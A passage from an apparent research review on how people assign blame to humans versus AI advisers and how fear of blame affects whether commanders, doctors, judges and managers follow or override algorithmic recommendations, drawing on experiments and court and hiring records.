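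Many of those who rejected the autonomous drone without knowing the risks probably assumed it was more dangerous. In a separate survey, 300 Americans put the chance of misidentifying a target at around 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the remote-controlled one. But those who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the human pilot, so beliefs about accuracy do not explain all of the reluctance.

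Concerns about responsibility influenced people's choice of drone much less than accuracy did. One group read that the risks were equal and that officers in the chain of command would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians. They were no more likely to choose the autonomous drone than people who read only that the risks were equal. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone respondents preferred.

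Rosendorf and others later ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

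Unlike an autonomous drone, an AI strategist advises and does not shoot. In January 2026, the pollster Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The countries were China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) report in *Beyond Killer Robots* that people in every country preferred the three uses that did not involve killing, such as finding safe evacuation routes. Among the three lethal uses, support was highest for identifying possible targets for air strikes, lower for suggesting attack options during combat, and lowest for a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

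Even the least popular use met no strong opposition, and its average fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. Suggesting attack options, the closest of the six uses to what an AI strategist does, was more acceptable than autonomous killing in all nine countries, so the public would probably not object to an AI adviser on principle.

Jungherr and colleagues found that a favourable view of AI in general was the best predictor of support for its military use. People who more readily accepted the use of military force were also more supportive. Believing that machines should never make life-and-death decisions barely affected support for the six uses as a whole, but it lowered support for the fully autonomous system. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more in favour of military AI, perhaps because they feared what other countries would do with it.

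The survey measures general acceptance of military AI. None of the respondents had just learned that an AI's advice had killed their own country's soldiers, and a public that accepts military AI could still turn against the commander who used it if that happened.

### Why people judge machines and humans differently

Researchers have proposed several causes for these differences, and no single one explains all the results.

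The first explanation, which Prahl gave for reactions to bad advice, is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect and so find their errors more surprising. This fits the lower acceptance of the algorithm's error in the story about John and the stronger wish to stop using it. Renier and colleagues tested the explanation by telling some participants that the algorithm usually did better than humans and others that it did equally well. People who expect perfection should be harder on the better algorithm, but the 406 people in this analysis accepted its error just as readily. They may have ignored one line in a short story, or their expectations of machines may not depend on the stated performance. Either way, surprise does not explain why people blame machines less.

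Perceived mind can explain that, because blame usually implies that someone could think about an action, foresee its effects and choose it. People who see little of this ability in a machine have less reason to blame it, or to be outraged by a decision that would look prejudiced if a person had made it. Joo's experiments support this most directly, because giving the AI a name and hobbies made people see more mind in it and blame it more. The same idea helps explain how people judge accidents, in which only a human can plead good intentions.

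People hold a human more responsible when the human works with an AI than with a colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues found that perceived autonomy, meaning how free people thought each team member was to act independently, accounted for this shift, while perceived mind did not. Participants saw the AI as following instructions and limits that others had set, and the human as the one who could question a decision. This explanation, based on controllability, also fits the falling blame for drone operators as machines take over, and the rising blame for an AI that chooses illegal means itself. The evidence for it is partly statistical. The researchers asked people about autonomy and responsibility in the same experiment and found that the answers were correlated, which doesn't prove that one caused the other.

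Controllability does little to explain why people would stop using an algorithm sooner than they would fire a person. Someone can reasonably think that a machine doesn't deserve blame, because it couldn't have done anything differently, and still want to stop using it because of the errors it might make in the future. This difference between blame and fitness for further use may be why the studies seem to disagree so often.

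Control matters most in how people blame a commander, because they assign responsibility to whoever seems to have had a choice. When a decision-support system only recommends plans, the commander still makes the choice. Making the system more human-like might shift a little blame to it, but the commander would still give the final approval.

### From ratings to real punishment

Participants in a scenario study are told exactly who made which mistake, whereas after a real failure the parties argue about it. Awad and colleagues describe the 2016 crash of a Tesla in Autopilot mode, which killed its occupant. Neither the system nor the driver had braked for a lorry crossing the road, and people in their experiments blamed the human more in cases of this kind. Rumours spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators later found no evidence for them. The press reaction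 matches the experimental results, but it also shows that blame can rest on a false story, a problem that participants in an experiment don't face.

People who read a scenario also judge it in isolation, whereas the public, as Awad and colleagues point out, would hear emotional details, read opinion pieces and listen to community leaders. They defend their method by noting that studies comparing hypothetical with real situations find large differences mainly in what people say they would do, and less in how they judge others. That defence is reasonable for a car crash between strangers, but a military failure under a politician whom half the country dislikes is harder to reproduce in a written scenario, because many people will have decided whom to blame before they know what the machine recommended.

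Giving a rating also has no consequences for the participant and does not punish anyone. A commander cannot tell from an average of 2.6 extra points out of 100 whether the army would end a career, because a promotion board either promotes an officer or doesn't. It is also unclear what people mean when they blame a machine. Awad and colleagues compare it to saying that a forest fire is to blame for driving people from their homes, which implies no punishment.

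The people who punish commanders and ministers also differ from the participants. They include superior officers, military courts, party colleagues and voters, each with their own interests. A superior who bought the AI system has a reason to blame the officer who used it, and an opposition party has a reason to blame the minister who allowed it. Voters may forgive a lost unit if the war is going well. None of these experiments measured whether officers were more or less likely to lose their command, or ministers their office, after following a machine's advice than after following a human's.

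Scenario studies are better evidence about what a commander is likely to fear than about the likely penalty. A commander who has heard that the public blames whoever trusted the machine may act on that belief even if it is exaggerated. How much such fears change people's choices is a separate question from how much blame they would receive.

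## Experiments on how fear of blame changes decisions

A leader who wants to avoid blame can choose the plan least likely to fail, or the plan whose failure people would judge most mildly. If these are different plans, the choice depends on how much milder the judgement would be.

Suppose an AI strategist's plan fails 20 percent of the time and the leader's own plan fails 30 percent of the time. Let *B*<sub>M</sub> be the blame for a failed plan that the machine recommended, and *B*<sub>O</sub> the blame for a failed override. A leader who cares only about blame compares 0.2 × *B*<sub>M</sub> with 0.3 × *B*<sub>O</sub>, and overrides the machine if

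*B*<sub>M</sub> / *B*<sub>O</sub> > 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5.

If a leader gets the same blame for a failure whether they followed the machine or overrode it, they follow the machine's better plan, which fails in 20 cases out of 100. If a failure after following the machine brings twice as much blame, they override it and fail in 30 cases out of 100.

Now suppose a patrol report gives the leader private information that raises the failure rate of the machine's plan to 40 percent, while the leader's own plan still fails 30 percent of the time. The leader should override the machine. But a leader who cares only about blame will follow the machine's worse plan if a failed override brings more than 0.4 / 0.3 = 4/3 times as much blame as a failed plan that the machine recommended. Fear of blame can therefore cause too many overrides or too few, and equal blame for both kinds of failure leads to the better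 plan in both examples.

Most leaders also care about the failure itself. If that loss is *L*, the leader in the first example compares 0.2 × (*L* + *B*<sub>M</sub>) with 0.3 × (*L* + *B*<sub>O</sub>). Even when failing with the machine's plan brings twice as much blame, the leader overrides the machine only if *L* is smaller than *B*<sub>O</sub>, meaning that losing the battle matters less to the leader than being blamed for losing it with their own plan. Blame changes decisions more easily when the plans are close in quality. With failure rates of 20 and 21 percent, a blame ratio above 1.05 is enough to make a leader who cares only about blame override the better plan, though this raises the chance of failure by only one percentage point.

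### Delegating a decision to avoid punishment

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether people make decisions with punishment in mind. Students in Zurich played a game for real money in groups of four. Player A could split 20 points equally, so that everyone got 5, or unfairly, so that A and player B got 9 each and the other two players got 1 each. A could also leave the choice to B, who gained as much as A from the unfair split. In some versions, one of the other two players could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the rest of the group. In another version, A could delegate the choice to a computerised die, which everyone knew had a 40 percent chance of choosing the unfair split.

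| What player A did | Average punishment of A, in points |
|---|---|
| Chose the unfair split | 4.27 |
| Left the choice to B, who chose the unfair split | 1.31 |
| Left the choice to B, who chose the fair split | 0.24 |
| Left the choice to the die, which gave the unfair split | 2.98 |
| Left the choice to the die, which gave the fair split | 0.56 |

When B made the unfair choice, B lost 3.96 points on average, so most of the punishment moved to B with the decision. The players seem to have expected this. Only 17 percent of A players delegated when nobody could punish them, but 56 percent did when somebody could. Delegating also earned A players the most, an average of 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. When other students played the game ten times, the share who delegated rose from 53 percent in the first five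 rounds to 66 percent in the last five.

The die protected A less than a person did, perhaps because there was nobody else to hold responsible. But A still lost less than the 4.64 points that A players in this version lost when they chose the unfair split themselves.

Like the die, an AI has no stake in the outcome, but it seems to weigh the options as a person would. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), which reports a later laboratory experiment, found that people who delegated a decision could avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person. This suggests that a leader who wants to escape blame has a reason to let a machine decide.

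People also seem willing to delegate to machines when nobody threatens to punish them. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, ran two experiments with 5,639 people. Participants either chose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children, or delegated the choice. The researchers paid out one donation in ten in the first experiment. Participants who could delegate to an AI did so significantly more often than those who could delegate to another participant.

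Participants who could delegate to the AI also rated its moral abilities more highly, particularly when the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people adjust their beliefs about the machine to justify handing over a decision they would rather not make. A leader who adjusted their beliefs this way would sincerely report that the AI was the better judge, and an investigator could easily mistake avoiding responsibility for justified trust.

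However, a commander who receives advice still makes the final decision, and so loses much of the protection from blame. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra compared punishment for selfish decisions after advice from an AI and from a human in *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (2025). People held selfish decision-makers more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice than a human's, but punished both equally. The responsibility ratings match Nyilasy and colleagues' finding that people assign more responsibility to someone who works with an AI, but the equal punishment suggests that such ratings may not predict punishment.

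### Judging people who consult a machine

Blame can also discourage a professional from consulting a machine. *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?* (Shaffer, Probst and colleagues, 2013) reports three scenario studies. In the first, participants rated a doctor who made a diagnosis unaided more positively on several qualities than one who used a computerised decision aid, but not more positively than one who asked an expert colleague. The lower ratings therefore came from using the machine rather than from seeking help. People who felt more in control of their own health disliked the aid more, while attitudes towards statistics made no difference.

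*The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust*, a newer scenario study, found a similar penalty in a high-risk case, where participants had less trust in the competence and integrity of doctors who used a decision-support system. It found no such penalty in a low-risk case. These studies measured people's impressions of doctors rather than blame after a mistake. They suggest that a commander might look weaker for consulting an AI strategist, especially before a dangerous operation, even if its advice is good.

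Doctors who consult a diagnostic aid tend to be blamed more for an error if they ignored its advice than if they followed it. *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids* (Nurek and Kostopoulou, 2023) describes experiments by Pezzo and Pezzo in which an aid was right more often than doctors in general. Students judged a doctor who harmed a patient by following the aid's wrong advice as less negligent than one who made the same mistake without an aid. When a doctor's error killed a patient, they judged the doctor more at fault for defying the aid than for following it.

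But when the doctor followed the aid and was right, people rated the decision lower than the same correct diagnosis made without an aid. Credit can therefore pull a leader in the opposite direction from blame. In the first example above, the machine's plan succeeds 80 percent of the time and the leader's own plan 70 percent. A leader who cares only about credit would override the machine if a success with their own plan earned more than 8/7 as much credit as a success with the machine's plan, which is only about 14 percent more.

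In Nurek and Kostopoulou's own experiment, 730 British adults imagined seeing a doctor about stomach pain. A computer program recommended a test to rule out a serious disease, and the doctor either ordered the test or did not. Before they learned the diagnosis, participants were about 20 points more satisfied on a 100-point scale when the doctor followed the program's advice to order a non-invasive test. But the program always recommended more caution, so participants may have liked the test rather than the doctor's willingness to follow a machine. People might not reward a commander for following an AI strategist's advice to cross a river, because that advice involves taking a risk.

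### Doctors who accept or reject treatment advice

Several teams have asked members of the public to act as jurors in imaginary lawsuits against doctors. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a patient with ovarian cancer for whom an AI recommended a dose of chemotherapy, either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version.

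Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means less blame. About 2,000 American adults took part, and 1,356 passed the checks. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts rather than juries.

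| AI's advice | Doctor's decision | Dose given | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose | Accepted | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

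(The paper gives the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint on a seven-point scale.)

In all four groups, people judged the doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. In the newer experiment, they judged the doctor about equally for rejecting and accepting unusual advice. In 2020, people rated the doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice slightly lower than the one who gave the unusual dose on its advice. Legal scholars had expected the opposite, because the law has traditionally favoured standard care.

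When doctors gave the same dose, Americans in 2020 rated it about 1.2 points higher if the AI had recommended it, whether the dose was standard or unusual. In 2023 the difference was about 0.4 points. The AI's support may have protected doctors less as people became more familiar with AI, but the 2023 experiment also used a different question and recruited people differently.

These results suggest that a commander would risk blame by overriding a machine that recommends what military doctrine also recommends. When the machine proposes something unorthodox, fear of blame would give the commander little reason to prefer either following or overriding it. This is encouraging because part of such a machine's value is in finding plans that the staff would not consider.

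The ratings are evidence about blame, but they don't show how courts decide negligence cases. Participants heard no expert witnesses and did not discuss the case with other jurors, and most real claims are settled. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's risk depends on both the chance of harm and the judgement that follows, as in the blame model. A doctor who is very confident that the AI is wrong may reduce the total risk by rejecting its advice, even if jurors would judge a failure more harshly.

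### Radiologists who disagree with an AI

The strongest evidence of a penalty for disagreement comes from radiology, where an AI often checks the same images as the doctor. Garris (2025) reports in *Fault Lines* that Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University gave more than 1,300 people two imaginary lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after treatment was delayed. One group read nothing about AI. The other four groups read that the radiologist had used an AI that either found the problem or missed it too, and some also learned how often the AI made errors.

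In the case of the brain bleed, these shares of participants sided with the patient against the radiologist:

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its all-clear results were wrong | About 33% |

Disagreeing with a correct AI hurt radiologists much more than agreeing with a wrong one protected them. The 6-point gap between the first two rows could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. A radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had found was worse off than one who had never used an AI. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right, so a doctor who contradicts it looks careless.

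These figures can stand in for the blame ratio in the model. After a failed override, 75 percent of jurors sided with the patient, against 50 percent after a failure in which the radiologist had accepted the machine's all-clear, a ratio of about 1.5. That exceeds the threshold of 4/3, so the leader with private information would follow the machine's plan even though it was worse. The comparison is rough because the share of jurors who side with a patient doesn't measure how severely they would punish the doctor.

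A penalty of this kind can improve some decisions. It discourages radiologists from carelessly dismissing correct warnings, and someone with no information beyond the AI's may do better by deferring. The problem arises when a radiologist has good reason to think that a warning is false. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, describes the incentive in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026): "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He argues that patients then face anxiety, discomfort and unnecessary tests. None of the imaginary lawsuits involved a patient harmed by a false alarm, so the experiments measured blame for only one kind of error.

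### Evidence of defensive decisions

Doctors worry about these judgements. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a series of interviews about psychiatry, doctors feared legal trouble if they followed flawed advice and if their own assessment differed from the AI's. One predicted that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which fear of a lawsuit was the third most common source of stress, affecting more than 52 percent.

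Worry may not lead to a defensive decision, and the interviews and the survey did not count how often doctors chose an option that they thought was worse for the patient. They also did not cover managers or officials, whose fears may concern promotion or re-election more than lawsuits. Among the experiments described here, only Bartling and Fischbacher's compared people's choices with and without the threat of punishment. The jump from 17 to 56 percent shows that people can respond strongly to expected punishment even when only a few francs are at stake. It does not predict how many commanders would override an AI strategist, because the players could gain by treating others unfairly and had no superior adviser to reject.

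### Changing the incentives

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, recommends recording the machine's advice and the human's reasons for accepting or rejecting it, partly so that anyone monitoring the system can see disagreements. The review does not test whether such records change blame or decisions. It also reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

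Recording only the machine's advice could make matters worse. The jurors who punished the radiologist for disagreeing with the AI could do so because they knew what it had found. Jurors might react the same way to a file that contains a correct warning but doesn't explain why the doctor ignored it.

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had found. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7 percent sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 percent when the radiologist had first read the scan without the AI and then again with it.

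If about 50 percent of mock jurors still sided with the patient when the radiologist accepted a wrong all-clear, the blame ratio would fall from about 1.5 to less than 1.1, and the leader with private information would override the machine. A commander could similarly write down a judgement before seeing the machine's plan. But the jurors were more lenient even though the radiologist was just as wrong, so the procedure could also protect people who look twice and stubbornly ignore good advice. The experiment did not test written reasons, or whether real radiologists would make better decisions under this procedure.

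Another proposal is to judge a decision by what the decider knew at the time. People do not reliably do this on their own. Bartling and Fischbacher's players knew the die's odds in advance. Even so, A lost 2.98 points when the die gave the unfair split and 0.56 when it gave the fair one, although A's decision was the same. British participants in Nurek and Kostopoulou's experiment showed a similar pattern. If the doctor had skipped a non-invasive test, satisfaction was about 16 points lower when the disease turned out to be serious than when it did not. If the doctor had followed the program's advice to order the test, the difference was less than 3 points.

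In the brain-bleed case in which the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed, telling judges the AI's error rates lowered the share siding with the patient from a half to about a third. An inquiry into a failed river crossing could likewise begin with the track records of the machine and the staff as they stood on the morning of the decision, and ask reviewers to assess the decision before they learn how the operation ended. None of these experiments tested whether such an inquiry would reduce blame or improve decisions.

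Users can also share responsibility with the developer or the institution. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41 percent of respondents favoured sharing legal responsibility for an AI's errors between the radiologist and the manufacturer, while another 41 percent expected the radiologist to bear it. The best evidence that sharing responsibility reduces the user's burden comes from Carro and Lagnado, whose participants saw the user as less of a cause of a theft when the story included the developer.

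Having others to blame does not always reduce self-blame. In the second of two experiments in *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues, 2024), 501 people identified mushrooms with the help of an AI and then imagined that its wrong advice had led them to poison someone. They blamed themselves and the AI about equally, and the developers less. Those who blamed the AI more did not blame themselves less.

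Sharing responsibility could also distort decisions if it covered only failures that come after following the machine's advice. Suppose an army promises to take half the blame when a commander follows the AI strategist and the plan fails, but none of it when an override fails. If the two failures would otherwise bring equal blame, a failed override now brings the commander twice as much blame, which is above the threshold of 4/3. The commander with the patrol report would then choose the AI's plan, which fails 40 percent of the time, over one that fails 30 percent of the time. To avoid this, the army would also have to share the blame when well-founded overrides fail.

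## Records of judges, managers and others who override algorithms

Judges, hiring managers and doctors override algorithms in decisions that affect other people and sometimes their own careers. Researchers can use records of these decisions to check whether the overrides improved the results, but a record usually contains the outcome of only the option that was chosen. If a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm recommended releasing, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Similarly, a firm does not learn how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

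### Finding the missing outcomes

American bail judges decide soon after an arrest whether, and on what conditions, a defendant can go home until the trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 such decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant points for facts such as age and previous convictions, and converted them into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with the highest new-arrest score, about 16 percent of cases. The judges could override it for any reason, and did so in 12 percent of the cases where it recommended release and 54 percent of those where it recommended detention.

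To find out whether these overrides helped, the researchers had to know how often defendants would have broken the rules if the algorithm had decided. But the records show rule-breaking only for defendants whom a judge released. If the judges had any skill, the low-scoring defendants they jailed were riskier than the low-scoring defendants they released, so counting only those released would make the algorithm look better than it was. Depending on whether all or none of the jailed defendants would have broken the rules, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

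Judges worked in rotation, so chance largely determined which judge a defendant got, and among people arrested at similar times, each judge saw a similar mix. When a judge released nearly everyone with a low score, researchers could therefore see how nearly all such people behaved, including those a stricter judge would have jailed. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. They drew a line through the points, extended it to a release rate of 100 percent, and repeated this for different score cutoffs.

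They then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest risk scores. Without this step, a strict judge might look skilled just for releasing few people. A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is riskier, but wants to release fewer people, gets the same result as the algorithm, so any difference comes from choosing different people to release.

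### Bail judges who overrode the algorithm

At the judges' own release rates, their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. The estimates for three ways of deciding show how poorly the judges chose:

| Who is released | Share of defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Those the judges chose | 83% | 15.9% |
| Those the algorithm recommended releasing | about 84% | 13.8% |
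| Everyone | 100% | 14.7% |

The released defendants misbehaved at a higher rate than the researchers estimated for all defendants. This implies that the jailed defendants would have misbehaved less often, if released, than those the judges did release, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. They also estimate that 69 percent did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The 69 percent figure is much less certain, with a margin of error of about 28 points either way. A more sophisticated algorithm would have beaten 95 percent of the judges.

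These results depend on extending the line to a release rate of 100 percent. When the researchers extended it only to the most lenient judge's release rate and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87 percent of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. The figure was 91 percent when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, since judges might have cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates. Fairness between races doesn't explain the gap either, since the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer.

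Bail decisions are an unusually clean test because the law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge who jailed a low-risk defendant for another reason was breaking the rules as well as deciding less accurately.

### Managers who hired against a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar pattern in 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and told managers to consider the rating but did not require them to follow it. Their data covered 445 managers and about 400,000 tested applicants, 91,000 of whom were hired. They measured the quality of a hire mainly by how long the person stayed. Half of all workers left within 99 days, after the firm had paid for weeks of training.

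An "exception" in this study is a yellow applicant hired while a green one is not, or a red one hired while a yellow or green one is not. Suppose ten greens and five yellows apply for five jobs, and the manager hires three greens and two yellows. Each yellow was hired ahead of seven greens, which makes 14 exceptions. Hiring all five yellows would have made 50 exceptions, the maximum, so the exception rate is 28 percent. The average exception rate in the firms was 22 percent.

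Workers stayed about 6 percent less time for each standard deviation increase in their manager's exception rate, which measures how often the manager overruled the test. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who did so more often should have hired people who stayed at least as long. The test itself lengthened the average stay by about a quarter, but by only about a tenth at locations with an exception rate one standard deviation above the average.

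The firms did not assign applicants to managers at random, so a manager with many exceptions might simply have had weak green applicants. Hoffman and colleagues checked this by looking at people whom a manager first passed over and then hired in a later month, which showed how long some of the passed-over applicants stayed in the job. Passed-over greens stayed about 4 percent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Greens and yellows passed over for a red applicant stayed 12 to 14 percent longer than that applicant.

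The records do not show job offers, so in some apparent exceptions a green applicant may have turned the job down. But the pattern also held in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs. Managers might also have accepted shorter stays to get faster workers, but in the six firms that recorded output per hour, there was no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people.

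Both sets of records show that the overrides were usually mistakes, but not whether people disliked the algorithm or had seen it fail. The overrides could have come from overconfidence, favouritism or a dislike of machines.

### What the successful overriders knew and did

The better bail judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates to the others, for defendants with similar scores, and gave similar weight to the facts that the algorithm also used. Years of experience, political party and a law degree did not predict which judges did better. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the better group, perhaps because police work rewards fast decisions. The judges' performance was fairly stable, since results in the first half of their cases predicted results in the second half.

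The groups seem to have differed in how they used facts that the judges saw in a report but the algorithm ignored, including homelessness, the details of the charge and warnings from court staff. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so the information they added was useful. The others did worse than their model because what they added was mostly noise.

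The weaker judges were stricter with defendants who had no telephone number or an address in another state, although these facts were only weakly related to risk. They were more lenient than the better judges towards defendants whose reports contained serious warning signs, and those signs did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug problems and finances, and less to race.

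The better judges also set money bail less often and more often required supervision, drug treatment or no contact with a victim. Some of their advantage may therefore come from changing what defendants did after release rather than from predicting it better.

The weaker and better judges differed most clearly in how they responded after hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case provided almost no information about the next defendants. Even so, judges' overall release rate fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, with no detectable fall in misconduct among those released. The weaker judges accounted for the drop, as their release rate fell by 5.6 points while that of the better judges barely changed.

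A commander who rejects this morning's crossing because of last week's ambush could be making the same mistake. But the ambush was the adviser's own error, so it is some evidence about the adviser, whereas the violent crime was almost no evidence about the defendants who came next.

The researchers could not reliably identify which judges beat the algorithm. They put a judge in the better group unless there was at least a 90 percent probability that the judge did worse, so that group probably includes some who did worse. On average, though, judges in that group cut misconduct by 1.5 points relative to the algorithm, while the others raised it by 3.5 points.

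Overrides have also helped when the machine was faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied child-welfare screeners, who use a risk score to help decide which reports about children to investigate. The system had miscalculated some of the scores, and the screeners rejected these more often than correct ones because they could compare each score with the report. Overriding selectively helped because the overrides were concentrated in cases where the machine was wrong. This does not show that the screeners would have improved on correct scores.

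Medical guidelines are a simple kind of fixed rule, so departing from one resembles an override. The evidence on these departures is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and others in which most departures from guidelines for a heart-rhythm disorder had no measurable justification in how patients respond to treatment. They also cite Finkelstein and others, who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. Human changes helped in supply-chain forecasting, where research by Fildes found that experts' large adjustments reduced error.

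### Overrides that serve another goal

An override can lower accuracy because the person has a different goal. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied courts in Virginia, where judges began in the early 2000s to receive a score for the risk that a non-violent offender would commit another crime. The scores were meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, and they did influence judges. Offenders whose scores fell just inside the range for which the guidelines recommended an alternative to prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just outside it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But fewer than half of the people with that recommendation avoided prison or jail.

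The score changed who went to prison but not how many did, and the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. They attribute this partly to judges' leniency towards the young. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so young offenders had high scores, but courts have long given young people milder sentences because they seem less to blame. The probability of imprisonment for young offenders rose by 4 points relative to older ones, whereas it would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation.

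Many of those overrides may have been correct given the wider purposes of sentencing, though they look like errors when judged only by crime prevention. This is the task mismatch that Lowens described, in which a machine's output covers only part of the question. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies may therefore have overestimated how many prediction errors judges make. A leader who rejects a machine's plan that offers a better chance of victory because it would kill too many civilians is in a similar position, unless the machine's calculation already included those deaths.

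### How a recommendation changes the cost of being wrong

None of these records measures blame directly. The closest evidence comes from Kentucky, where judges were already receiving an algorithm's predictions when a new law added recommendations. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of recommendations from that of predictions, since the two usually come together. A prediction estimates how risky a defendant is, while a recommendation gives the judge a course of action and may also protect the judge from blame if the decision goes wrong.

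Before June 2011, court officers could tell judges by telephone whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The new law kept the same risk calculation but added a recommendation to release everyone at low or moderate risk without money bail, with no recommendation for high-risk defendants. If judges cared only about predictions, the recommendation should not have changed their decisions, because it contained no new information about the defendant.

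Albright's model shows why it might matter anyway. The public can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime. It cannot see the mistake when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant released without money bail breaks the rules, and *C* the cost to the judge's reputation if that happens. Let *q* be the probability that the defendant ends up in jail if the judge demands money, and *D* the cost to the judge of having jailed someone. The judge demands money if

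*p* × *C* > *q* × *D*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *q* is 50 percent, *D* is 1 and *C* is 5. The judge demands money whenever the risk is above 10 percent. If a recommendation to release halves the blame for a bad outcome, so that *C* is 2.5, the threshold rises to 20 percent. The judge now releases defendants with a 15 percent risk, although nobody's estimate of their risk has changed.

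Across about 131,000 cases, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 percent, for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants as soon as the law took effect. It did not rise in the same way for high-risk defendants. Near the line between moderate and high risk, the increase was about 6 points, from a base of 16 percent.

The law had also made judges consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored, so part of the increase might have come from the prediction. Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the cases in which they had not, the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common near the line. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, whom judges could have recognised as low-risk without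 an algorithm.

The study therefore gives strong evidence that a recommendation changes decisions by itself. Reduced blame is only an inferred reason for this, because Albright had no measure of criticism, complaints or lost elections. Judges may have followed the recommendation out of duty to the legislature it came from, or to avoid giving a reason for departing from it, even if a few words were enough. Her supporting evidence on blame is anecdotal. Judges in New York have told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal partly because a man who went on to kill had been released on low bail that was inconsistent with his risk assessment.

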